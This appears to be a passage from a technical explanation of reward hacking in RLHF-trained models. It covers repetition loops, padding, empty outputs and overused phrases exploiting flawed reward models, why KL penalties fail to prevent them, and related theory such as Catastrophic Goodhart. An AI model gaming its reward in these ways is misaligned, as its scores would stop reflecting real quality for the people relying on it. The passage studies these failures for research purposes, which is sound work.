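A reward model learns from answers that people have rated, and almost none of those may be badly repetitive. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) showed the consequences with small translation models in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*. They trained a German-to-English translator by reinforcement learning and used BLEURT, a model fitted to experts' ratings of translations, as the reward. Of the 247,157 rated translations, only 58, or about 0.02%, had more than 40% repeated 3-grams.

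Training raised the average BLEURT score, which served as the reward, from 63.9 to 65.5 on the test set. The researchers separately examined source passages of more than 180 tokens. Over the first 45,000 training steps, translations of these passages with more than 40% repeated 3-grams scored 42.7 on average, slightly higher than the 42.3 for those with less than 20%. As training continued, both the scores and the repetition rose. One translation with 39.7% repeated 3-grams begins as a list of fictional orphans and breaks down into a string of "and then, you know".

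A lead of 0.4 points is too small to show that BLEURT favours repetition, and the two groups may have come from source passages of different difficulty. It does show that heavy repetition carried almost no penalty for the translator, so repetition could grow along with anything else that raised the score. A large β did not prevent this, partly because a reference model can assign a high probability to repetitive text.

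Gaps in the reward model's training data can also cause the opposite fault, outputs that are too short. Pang and colleagues trained a summariser with a reward for being faithful to the source articles. The shortest summary in the reward model's training data had seven tokens, so the model had not learned to penalise shorter ones. More than 90% of the trained summariser's outputs were empty or only one or two tokens long, which left little room to contradict the article.

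In another experiment, the reward led a translation model to overuse ellipses. Experts had marked up to five errors in each of a set of Chinese-to-English translations, and Pang and colleagues trained a model to predict, for each token, whether it lay outside any error. That prediction was the token's reward. The experts had labelled 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") error-free, so an ellipsis always earned close to the maximum. Because the token rewards were added together, an extra ellipsis raised the total whether or not the sentence needed one. During training, ellipses spread to more than three quarters of the translations. The supervised translator had scored 23.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, but the models trained with this reward never exceeded 21.0.

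In other runs, the models overused other expressions. One translation model overused "conduct", a word that made up 0.01% of the tokens in the ratings and was error-free about 95% of the time. It wrote that 66 countries "have been able to conduct the evidence" of a virus. Another kept writing "in accordance with". A phrase like this may occur only once in each answer, so a repetition score for single answers would miss it. Pang and colleagues suspect that if a developer suppressed one such phrase, training would lead to overuse of another, perhaps harder to spot.

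A reward model can be highly accurate on held-out data and still lead to these failures. To test this under controlled conditions, the researchers had a model complete Sudoku grids, which are easy to check. They marked invalid grids as valid in 0.05% of the reward model's training examples, and made these the only examples ending in 7. The reward model judged 99.3% of unseen grids correctly. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the generated grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid.

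A second Sudoku experiment suggests that penalizing repetition alone may not solve the problem. In the reward model's training data, 99.9% of the invalid grids had a repeated number among the last nine cells. The policy learned to avoid those repeats, which earned it an average reward above 0.98, but 92.8% of its grids without them were still wrong.

### Sequence Tutor, an early combined defence

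*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017) combined a shaped reward with a reference model, partly to correct repetition. It started with a small recurrent network, a predecessor of today's language models, trained on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. The network's melodies were dull, and in 100,000 of them, 63.3% of the notes belonged to a stretch that repeated one note excessively.

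The researchers kept a frozen copy of this network as the reference model and trained another copy to maximise

E[r] / c − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is a reward for following rules of melody. Multiplying the whole expression by c gives the RLHF objective with β = c. They used c = 0.5 because they liked the resulting melodies best.

The rules drew on a composition textbook. Among other things, they rewarded a melody for staying in key, starting on the home note of the key and repeating a motif (a short recurring figure). But they subtracted 100 each time the network repeated a single note excessively, while a unique highest or lowest note added only 3.

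Jaques and colleagues compared three training methods, Q, Ψ and G. In each, a network estimates how much reward will follow from each possible next note. The Q method adds the note's log-probability under the reference model to the reward. The Ψ method follows the objective above exactly, and its network learns a value that already includes the reference model's log-probability. The G method follows the same objective, but its network learns only a correction. To choose each note, the policy multiplies the reference model's probability by the exponential of that correction.

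| | Original network | Q | Ψ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessively repeated notes | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Melodies that start on the home note | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Notes that belong to a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |

All three methods almost eliminated excessive repetition, but the G melodies still contained runs of repeated notes. Jaques and colleagues attribute this to G using the reference model's probabilities directly, because that model gave repeated notes a high probability.

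The 0.03% in the table can be consistent with what they heard. If we ignore a note's effect on later notes, the best policy under this objective gives each note a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(r/c). A penalty of 100 with c = 0.5 multiplies a note's probability by e^(−200), which is practically zero. A repeat that falls short of "excessive" does not receive this penalty and keeps much of the probability the reference model gave it. The shorter runs were presumably neither penalized nor counted. In theory the Ψ and G methods lead to the same policy, so the difference between their melodies probably reflects how well each network learned.

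Listeners recruited online compared pairs of melodies and gave 192 ratings. They preferred the melodies from all three methods to the original network's, and those from Q and Ψ to those from G. The reference model was also necessary. A network trained on the rules alone kept almost nothing of what it had learned from real songs. The reference model gave the network's notes an average probability of about 0.026, which is what random choice among the 38 possible actions would produce.

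In the second experiment, the researchers trained a network on molecules written as strings of characters, in which C stands for carbon and N for nitrogen. They then rewarded it for generating valid molecules that resembled drugs and were easy to make. Part of the reward was logP, a measure of how readily a substance dissolves in an oily liquid compared with water. The network exploited the reward by repeatedly generating the one-letter molecule "N" and by writing "CCCCC...", a long chain of carbon atoms with an unrealistically high logP.

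The reference model did not prevent either behaviour, so Jaques and colleagues had to add penalties for any string that was shorter than every string in the training data or had more consecutive carbons than any of them. With these in place, the share of valid molecules rose from 30.3% to 35.8% and the average logP from 2.07 to 4.21. But a separate score for resemblance to known drugs fell from 0.678 to 0.417, because the network still tended to produce simple molecules with a lot of carbon. Carbon was highly probable under the reference model, and simple strings were more likely to be valid, so the objective still favoured such molecules after the penalties had removed the extreme cases.

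### Repetition in recent training

Rewards for individual reasoning steps have made repetition a problem again in large models. Zhang and colleagues saw reward rise as accuracy fell in their training runs, and traced the divergence to repetition. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, with several process reward models and tracked an n-gram repetition score that runs from 0 to 1. Under two existing designs, the reward climbed quickly, the answers became excessively long, and the repetition score approached 1.

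Many process reward models score each step without accounting for how it relates to the others, so a correct step can score just as high when it is repeated. If a step scores 0.9 and training adds up the scores, writing it ten times gives a total reward of 9.

Zhang and colleagues proposed a reward of log(1 − h) for each step, where h is the estimated probability that the reasoning goes wrong at this step, given that it was right until then. Under this reward, repetition did not come to dominate the model's output. The resulting model solved 43.3% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 10.0% and 13.3% for the models trained with the two older designs. The researchers credit how their reward links each step to the final answer. It probably also helps that an extra step can't raise the total reward, since the logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is never positive.

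DPO can make loops rarer when the training comparisons include them. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained models to transcribe scanned documents, a task in which a model may repeat one line until it reaches its output limit. They used DPO and deliberately kept looping transcriptions as the rejected answers. Loops became rarer in all five models. On a test of 496 pages in Brazilian Portuguese, the rate for one small Gemma model fell from 16.13% after supervised fine-tuning to 4.03% after DPO. Another model's rate fell from 1.61% to 0.20%, though this was a drop from only eight pages to one.

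Loops are still frequent in this kind of work. Cardoso and colleagues found loop rates from 0.6% to 34% among the open models they tested as released, and one fine-tuned version reached 52%. They reported no rates for commercial models.

Verbosity is almost certainly more common than repetition in everyday use, although no study seems to have counted both in the same answers. Current models pad even simple answers, while loops depend much more on circumstances and are more likely with small models, greedy decoding and hard problems. Pipis and colleagues also tested ordinary instruction-tuned models on the contest problems. Several hardly looped even under greedy decoding, though Llama 3.1 8B and a small Qwen model were exceptions.

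These counts cover only verbatim loops. An answer that makes the same point three times in different words would pass an n-gram test, and researchers would probably class it as verbose. Verbatim loops are rarer but use more computing time when they occur, because the model keeps writing until it reaches its length limit. In some of the tests by Cardoso and colleagues, a single looping request nearly doubled the computing time for a whole set of requests.

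## The penalty for departing from the reference model

In Sequence Tutor, the reference model kept the trained melodies close to real songs, but runs of repeated notes remained because that model gave them a high probability. The KL penalty in RLHF works the same way, and the exact solution of the RLHF objective shows how this one term can both keep outputs close to the reference model's and preserve the repetition in them.

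### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, the policy divides its probability among all possible answers y. The objective is to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

while the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the standard derivation. It adds a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

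r(y) − β (log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

The terms β and λ are the same for every answer, so they only contribute a constant factor to π(y). Solving for π(y) gives

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all answers. To check that this is the maximum, one can substitute it back into the objective, which then becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The policy has no influence on the first part, and the divergence in the second part reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π\*.

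The best policy is therefore the reference model's own distribution, with each answer reweighted by exp(r/β). An answer with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its reward. For any two other answers a and b, the odds are

π\*(a) / π\*(b) = (π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)) · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

A one-point advantage in reward multiplies an answer's odds by 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

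Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. The table gives each answer's reference probability and reward, both invented, and its probability under the best policy.

| | Reward | Reference model | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 1 | 60.0% | 47% | 33% | 2% |
| Padded | 2 | 39.9% | 52% | 59% | 12% |
| Looping | 6 | 0.1% | 1% | 8% | 86% |

The penalty holds back a hack that is rare under the reference model far better than one that is common. The padded answer scores only one point more than the concise one, yet it is already the most common answer at β = 2. The loop scores five points more than the concise answer but stays at 1%, because it is 600 times less probable under the reference model. If the loop's reward were 2, the same as the padded answer's, its share would be only 0.2% even at β = 0.5, compared with 83% for the padded answer.

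This protection can weaken quickly as β falls. If a hack is k times less probable than another answer under the reference model but earns Δ more reward, it becomes the more probable answer once β drops below Δ / log k. Padding overtakes the concise answer at β = 2.45, and the loop does so at β = 0.78. As β falls from 1 to 0.5, the loop grows from a small share of the output to most of it.

### Why β means little without the reward's scale

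The solution depends on the reward and β only through the ratio r/β, so multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. If the rewards in the example were 2, 4 and 12, the best policy at β = 1 would loop 86% of the time. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt does not change the best policy, because it multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels.

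Comparisons between answers determine the order of a reward model's scores better than their spread. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still lead to different policies. If a developer switches to a reward model whose scores are twice as far apart and keeps β the same, the penalty has half as much weight relative to the reward.

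β values from different studies can therefore be compared only if the reward scales are comparable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports a best value of around 0.01 to 0.02, but its penalty is not necessarily weaker than one with β = 0.1 in another study. Some researchers first rescale the reward, for example so that the reference model's answers have a mean score of 0 and a variance of 1, which makes β more comparable across studies.

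### How the penalty is charged token by token

A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, so the logarithm is a sum. The penalty splits up in the same way. For each token yₜ, given the prompt and the tokens before it, the policy pays

β · (log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) − log π_ref(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎))

In the usual computation, as Lambert describes it, the policy generates an answer, the policy and the reference model each compute the probability of every token in it, and the program sums the differences between their log probabilities. The reference can be an earlier checkpoint from the same reinforcement learning run instead of the fine-tuned model.

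The differences are in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the difference is log 3, or 1.1 nats. If the policy gives it 0.2 and the reference model 0.4, the difference is −0.7 nats, which slightly reduces the total penalty. The total can be negative for a single answer, but not on average over the policy's own output.

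The reward model usually scores only the finished answer, whereas the penalty applies at each token. The size of the penalty depends on the preceding text, including what the policy has already written. A word that would be bizarre at the start of an answer can incur almost no penalty if the policy has just written it ten times.

### Early use in language models

Researchers used KL penalties to train dialogue agents before large language models existed. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to a pretrained 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with rewards learned from human comparisons. In one set of tasks, the model continued a passage of fiction by 24 tokens in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. In another, it summarised news articles and Reddit posts.

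Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the output varied and to keep the policy within the range of texts where the reward model is reliable. In the fiction tasks, the penalty was also part of the task, since the labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

One policy was trained without the penalty, on the score of a classifier that rates how positive a text is. It wrote the same continuation after three unrelated passages, including the words "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated such text 99.97% likely to be positive. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for varied output also produced gibberish, so randomness alone did not keep the text readable.

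Training runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target for the KL divergence and let β adapt. After each batch they computed

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

and multiplied β by 1 + 0.1e. With a target of 6 nats and a current divergence of 9, the error is 0.5. The limit cuts it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. A hundred such steps in a row would make β about seven times as large. The targets were 6 nats for the descriptive style and 10 for the cheerful one. The summarisers used a fixed β of 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit.

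An adaptive coefficient holds the policy's distance from the reference model steady, but the developer still has to choose that distance. The coefficient can also react too late. In one PPO run in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the policy had already moved far from the reference model when the penalty grew large enough to dominate the reward, and the reward then fell in the middle of training.

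Training may not reach the best policy given by the formula. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the best possible reward at small divergences, and their policies fell well short of it after two million continuations. Longer training closed most of the gap. A run can therefore look safe at a given β partly because it stopped early.

### Whether the penalty suppresses padding and loops

The argument for the penalty is that degenerate text is improbable under the reference model, so a policy penalized for producing improbable text will avoid degenerate text.

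The claim that degenerate text is improbable holds for the sentiment policy's gibberish and for the "captivating cosmic threads" of the slide presentation described earlier, but it often fails for padding. A supervised model trained on wordy answers assigns high probability to an opening compliment, a restatement of the question and a closing offer of help. The penalty then does little to discourage them and may even discourage leaving them out.

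The penalty can keep a policy's text fluent without keeping it good, as a bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code showed. The bug reversed the sign of the reward, but the penalty still held the policy to natural language. Because the instructions had told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the policy learned to produce such text fluently from any starting point, however innocent. Without the penalty, a reversed reward would usually have produced nonsense.

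In a milder case, their summarisers trained by reinforcement learning without prior supervised fine-tuning copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labellers preferred the copied summaries to ones written by people, perhaps because copying is quick to check and usually keeps a summary accurate. Copied sentences are ordinary prose, so the penalty could do little to discourage copying. The models rarely repeated themselves within a summary.

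In a loop, the first repeat of a sentence may be very improbable, but after several repeats, another is the most probable continuation, as the experiments on self-reinforcing loops showed. *Bayesian Repetition Penalty* (2026) attributes this to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, because each occurrence of a token makes it more relevant to the next prediction.

This affects the size of the penalty. If the reference model shows some behaviour in a share p of its answers, the penalty for a policy that always shows it can be as low as log(1/p) nats. In the example with three answers, the penalty would be 6.9 nats for always looping and 0.9 nats for always padding. If the reference model looped in one answer out of twenty, the penalty for always looping could be as low as 3 nats, no matter how long the loops ran.

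A policy that falls into a verbatim loop incurs most of the KL penalty when it enters the loop. Suppose that entering adds 5 nats of divergence from the reference model and each repeat adds almost nothing, while another policy writes 500 tokens of padding in a style slightly different from the reference model's, at 0.05 nats per token. The padding adds 25 nats, five times as much as the loop. At β = 0.1, the loop would have to raise the reward by only 0.5 to offset its penalty, and the padding by 2.5. These figures are illustrative. Nobody seems to have measured the divergence a verbatim loop adds in a policy trained with RLHF, and padding in the reference model's own style would add much less than 25 nats.

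A result in *From Given to Gathered Evidence* (2026), a paper on training models for medical reasoning, makes the limit precise for a single point in a text. If the reference model gives a total probability p to the tokens that would continue a repetition, and the divergence between the two models at that point is d, the policy's probability for those tokens is at most

p + √(d/2)

With p = 0.01 and d = 0.02, the policy can continue the repetition at most 11% of the time. Once the loop is under way and p has risen to 0.95, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer restricts the policy. According to the paper, the bound does not guarantee fewer repeated sequences after training.

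Small increases in the per-token chance of entering a repetition loop add up over an answer. If the reference model has a 0.01% chance of entering a loop at each of 500 tokens, it loops in about 5% of answers. A policy that raises this chance to 0.5% loops in about 92%. Its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.015 nats per token until it enters the loop, or 2.7 nats per answer on average.

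Even where the penalty for bad text is large, the policy will avoid such text only if the penalty exceeds the gain in reward. A large enough error in the reward model can outweigh any finite penalty. Practitioners have seen large divergences and repetition together. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) reports discarding every run that ended with a divergence above 20, because in the researchers' experience the model tended to hack the reward in such runs by repeating itself. A high divergence may thus be a useful warning, although a low one doesn't rule out repetition.

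The penalty also discourages improvements. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) describes a model that had to apply what it had learned on seven-digit numbers to eight-digit ones. Success depended on a few critical tokens, and under the standard penalty the probability of getting them right often fell back to its initial level. Weighting the penalty differently from token to token let the model keep its gains and perform significantly better. A uniform penalty can therefore be too weak to stop a loop and too strong at the few tokens where the policy most needs to change.

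### Rare answers with extreme rewards

Two theoretical papers examine whether a small divergence guarantees acceptable behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the measured reward U as the sum of the true value V and an error X. Its conclusion depends on how often the reference model's responses have extremely large errors.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. If a reward has such a distribution, Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference model. This policy almost always behaves like the reference model but very occasionally gives an answer with an enormous reward.

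For example, suppose the reference model's answers exceed a reward of t with probability 1/t². A policy that gives answers with rewards above 1,000 in 1% of cases raises its average reward by about 20 points, with a KL divergence from the reference model of about 0.08 nats. A policy that gives answers with rewards above 1,000,000 in one case out of 100,000 gains as much with a divergence of only about 0.00015 nats. If the probability of exceeding t were e^(−t) instead, the divergence would be about 10 nats for both policies.

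When the true value is light-tailed and errors make the reward heavy-tailed, a policy can therefore earn unlimited reward while its answers are no more valuable than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They think a fixed target for the divergence, such as the one Ziegler and colleagues used, would probably have the same result under heavy-tailed errors.

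The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together. They also prove that if the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit, then the true value achieved by the best policy grows without limit as β approaches zero.

Independence is a strong assumption, but it is not enough to assume only that the error averages zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which this weaker assumption holds and true value follows a standard normal distribution. The reward is exact for unusually good or bad answers but has a large random error for ordinary ones. If one selects only answers with very high rewards, almost all of them are ordinary answers with large positive errors, and their average true value falls back to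 zero. Reward models may have a similar problem, since they have seen few examples of unusual text and their errors depend on the kind of text.

The researchers tested two open reward models to find out which case applies in practice. One had 1.4 billion parameters, and the other, Starling, had 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

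They also searched for token sequences with especially high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable under the Llama model that using it in 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This result is reassuring, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and both models are now old.

The finite length of answers also limits the objection. A reward over finitely many texts has a maximum, so it can't be strictly heavy-tailed, though it can behave that way over the range that matters. Loops might come close to this if a developer adds up rewards over reasoning steps. The sum would grow with the length of the loop, and because repetition reinforces itself, very long loops could be much more common than an exponential law implies. This is a guess that no experiment in the paper tests.

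A bounded reward would prevent the catastrophe that the theorem describes, but systematic errors would still be enough to cause ordinary reward hacking. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seem to be light-tailed, yet they note that earlier experiments found overoptimisation. They suspect that high errors and low quality tend to occur together. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

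### Simple behaviour that costs little

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) raises the second objection, which bears more directly on repetition. A reference model only imitates the people whose conduct developers trust, and its training data is too limited to rule out things those people would never do. It must therefore give those things some probability, and reinforcement learning can then make them common.

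Suppose a person never does something, but the reference model gives it a probability of 0.5%. A policy identical to the reference model receives no penalty, although its divergence from the person is infinite. Training the reference model well makes the person's behaviour probable under the model, but the model can still give probability to things the person would never do.

Cohen and colleagues prove their main theorem for an idealised imitator that predicts using every computer program that fits its past data, with more weight on shorter programs. For each such program, there is another that behaves identically until some new event occurs and then pursues the reward, so past data can't distinguish the two. If the second program is ten bits longer, it has about 1/1,024 of the first one's weight, so a policy can switch to its behaviour with a KL divergence from the imitator of about 6.9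 nats.

In general, the penalty for a policy with near-maximal reward is bounded by the length of the shortest descriptions of the reward function, the new event, and a number that sets how close the policy gets to the maximum. The bound doesn't depend directly on the length of the episode or the amount of training data. More data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but this raises the bound extremely slowly.

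A loop fits this pattern, since "repeat the last sentence" is about as short as a description of a behaviour can be. The theorem doesn't apply directly to language models, which are not ideal imitators of this kind, so Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment with the base version of Mixtral, an open model.

In the experiment, the policy wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral, which was also the reference model, wrote the student's. The reward was a small classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. With an ordinary fixed penalty, the policy either never learned anything or found a good strategy, after which the penalty no longer restrained it. The experiment instead used a policy whose total divergence from Mixtral could not exceed 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token transcript.

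With a budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The first few empty turns used much of the policy's budget, but later ones used very little. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewarded turns into the transcript and again used the budget roughly once. With 10 nats, the policy used nearly all of its budget trying to force silence but could not do so completely.

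This is the closest result to a direct measurement of the penalty for a loop. The repeated turn was empty rather than a sentence, so the figures may not carry over, but the timing of the penalty matches the argument about loops. Mixtral also seems unlikely to have learned the silence from people. Ten nats correspond to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps responding to a student with silence in even that share of real conversations.

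GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and judged the reference model's teacher better than the 10-nat policy's in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat policy's in 88.7%. When the researchers lengthened the episodes without changing the total budget, empty turns became a larger share of the conversation at 20 nats and stayed at about the same share at 10, even though the divergence per token fell in both cases. A training log that reports only the average per token could make a loop look harmless. For example, if the only divergence is 5 nats at the start of a 1,000-token loop, the average is 0.005 nats per token.

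The experiment shows that a simple and unhelpful pattern, such as silence, can fit within a fairly tight budget. It doesn't confirm the theorem's claim that the policies with the highest rewards tend to be simple, since a high reward wasn't what made silence simple.

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference model rather than replacing KL divergence. A limit on total variation distance, another measure of the difference between two distributions, would do worse because only reward-maximising actions would become more probable, even with a perfect reference model. Their reference model would be a pessimistic imitator, which keeps several plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the imitator gives it 0, and no policy with a finite KL divergence from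 the imitator can take it.

The resulting probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remaining probability is the chance that the imitator asks for help. If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, the penalty for departing from the imitator is at least as strict as a penalty for departing from the person would be. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large language model, so the remedy is untested. To prevent repetitive loops, it would also require trusted people who don't write them and models good enough to have learned that these people don't.

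### References that move or adapt

A fixed reference model becomes a worse standard as the policy improves. The easiest response is to replace it occasionally with a recent checkpoint of the policy, so that training can continue beyond the original limit. But repeated replacement weakens the penalty. If the policy reaches its optimum and then serves as the reference model for another round with the same reward, the formula for the best policy gives a new optimum proportional to π_ref · exp(2r/β). After n rounds, the result is the same as a single round with β divided by n. In the example with three answers, two rounds at β = 1 would take the loop from 8% to 86%, although the change in each round would look moderate when measured against that round's reference model.

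Some developers of reasoning models leave out the penalty to encourage long chains of thought. *MiroMind-M1* (2025) notes that the policy can then drift far from its starting point and adds a repetition penalty to stabilise training.

In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) keep the reference model but use it as an editor. The policy writes an answer, and the reference model receives the question and that answer, with instructions to copy the answer word for word if it is good and otherwise make the smallest necessary corrections. Training then adds a supervised loss, −log π(corrected answer), with weight η, to make the corrected version more probable. The constraint should be stronger when the policy writes worse answers, however far the policy has moved from the reference model.

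The editor sometimes makes an answer worse, and does so more often as the policy improves. Ma and colleagues therefore use a correction only if it receives a higher reward than the original. They also avoid measuring a KL divergence from the editor, because the editor may copy a word correctly while giving it a different probability than the policy does, and such differences don't indicate quality.

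They first compared three versions of PPO on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model: one with a KL penalty, one with the editor and one with no constraint. They trained on 179,000 dialogue examples, scored by a reward model, and separately on 5,000 programming problems, scored by running the code. With the KL penalty, both the divergence and the reward levelled off early. Without any constraint, the reward rose at first and then suddenly collapsed. With the editor, the reward and the divergence both kept rising.

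The test settings favoured the editor. Ma and colleagues wanted a case in which the policy had to move far from the reference model, so they raised the learning rate until PPO with the penalty began to collapse, adjusted β until it was stable again, and used the same settings for the editor. The comparison shows that the editor can help in such a case, but a lower learning rate might have narrowed the difference. A higher reward-model score on dialogue doesn't prove that the answers were better.

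The programming results are more reliable, because tests show whether the code works. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with DAPO, the variant of GRPO described earlier, and with a version that added the editor. They list a KL coefficient of 0.01 for DAPO. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on its first attempt.

| | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ | Average |
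|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8 | 11.6 | 36.2 | 40.2 | 25.2 |
| DAPO | 18.0 | 15.9 | 39.4 | 43.9 | 29.3 |
| DAPO with the editor | 20.7 | 19.9 | 44.4 | 46.8 | 33.0 |

The editor's version is better on all four tests. Its average gain over DAPO is 3.7 percentage points, or about 13%. The 30.8% gain that Ma and colleagues report is relative to the model before training. Training took 48% longer, at 26.3 hours instead of 17.8 on the same four processors.

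The editor's influence shrank as intended. Late in training it improved fewer than 10% of the answers, but Ma and colleagues report that these corrections still helped. In one example, the policy's program compiled but failed its tests because of a single wrong index. The editor reproduced the program up to the mistake and corrected it from there, which raised the reward from −0.3 to the maximum of 1.0. A larger η sped up learning at first but made the policy's answers to a problem more alike and lowered the final reward. Removing the filter also made training worse.

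In one of the dialogue examples, the policy was asked about the history of the Oxford dictionary and wrote until it reached its length limit, stopping mid-sentence. The editor kept only the first complete sentence. This made the answer much shorter and removed the unfinished ending, but the remaining sentence wrongly describes the dictionary as a supplement to the *Oxford English Dictionary*.

Ma and colleagues evaluated their method by reward, divergence and whether the code worked, so it is unclear how much the method reduces verbosity or repetition. The filter could hinder both reductions. If a reward model scores long answers higher, cutting the padding lowers the score and the filter discards the correction. If it does not penalise repetition, deleting a repeated paragraph may not raise the score enough to pass. The method is most promising where the reward is reliable, as with code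 that has good tests. It also depends on how well the reference model can edit, and Ma and colleagues expect difficulty with very long answers, where the model has to reproduce the whole text without losing its structure.

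## Penalties on length and repetition

The KL penalty does little to reduce padding that is already common in the reference model's answers. Developers can penalize length or repetition directly by adding a term to the reward. Such a term changes which policy is best, whereas classical reward shaping is meant to leave the best policy unchanged.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Shaping rewards, given along the way, can help a program learn a task whose main reward comes late, but the program may pursue them instead of the task. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng et al., 1999) describes a program learning to ride a bicycle that rode in circles to collect its shaping reward.

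Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following reward for each move from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. With γ = 1, a cyclist who gains 5 points by approaching the goal loses 5 by riding back, so circling earns nothing. Ng and colleagues proved that reward additions of this form never change the best policy. Without further assumptions about the task, any other addition may change it.

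For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and γ is normally 1. Over an answer of T tokens, the additions sum to

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)) = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The end state has a potential of zero by convention, because no reward can follow it. The shaping terms therefore sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the prompt. For example, a developer could subtract 0.01 from the reward for each token and add the total back at the end. This might change how quickly the policy learns, but the net penalty would be zero for both a 30-token answer and a 300-token answer.

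*Reward Bias Substitution* treats the whole answer as a single action, and in that setting potential-based shaping is exactly a shift that depends only on the prompt. As the formula for the best policy showed, such a shift cancels. A length penalty does not cancel, because it lowers the reward of some answers to a prompt more than others. With a charge of λ for each of an answer's n tokens, the best policy becomes

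π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) · exp(−λn / β)

The last factor can be absorbed into the reference model, so the length penalty has the same effect as using a reference model that assigns more probability to short answers. With λ = 0.000625 and β = 0.1, every additional 100 tokens cuts an answer's odds by almost half.

The formula also explains the results of an experiment on wording. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) describes models that were trained with a length penalty and could choose between wordings such as "the king's crown" and "the crown of the king". Without a KL penalty, every run with a positive length penalty ended up using only the shorter variant of the trained constructions, because even a tiny length penalty makes the shorter of two equally rewarded wordings optimal. With a KL penalty, the preference for the shorter variant grew more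 gradually as the length penalty increased, since a difference of two tokens then multiplies the odds of the shorter variant by only exp(2λ/β).

### Four forms of length penalty

The forms differ in which answers they penalize. In the invented example below, five answers to one prompt average 400 tokens, and R is the reward before any penalty.

- A linear charge gives R − λn, with λ = 0.000625.
- A charge beyond a limit costs nothing up to 600 tokens, then rises evenly to 1 at 1,000 tokens.
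- A conditional charge applies the linear charge only to answers with R of at least 0.8.
- A multiplicative discount gives R / (1 + αn/n̄), where n̄ is the average length and α = 0.5.

With these settings, all four halve the reward of the long good answer.

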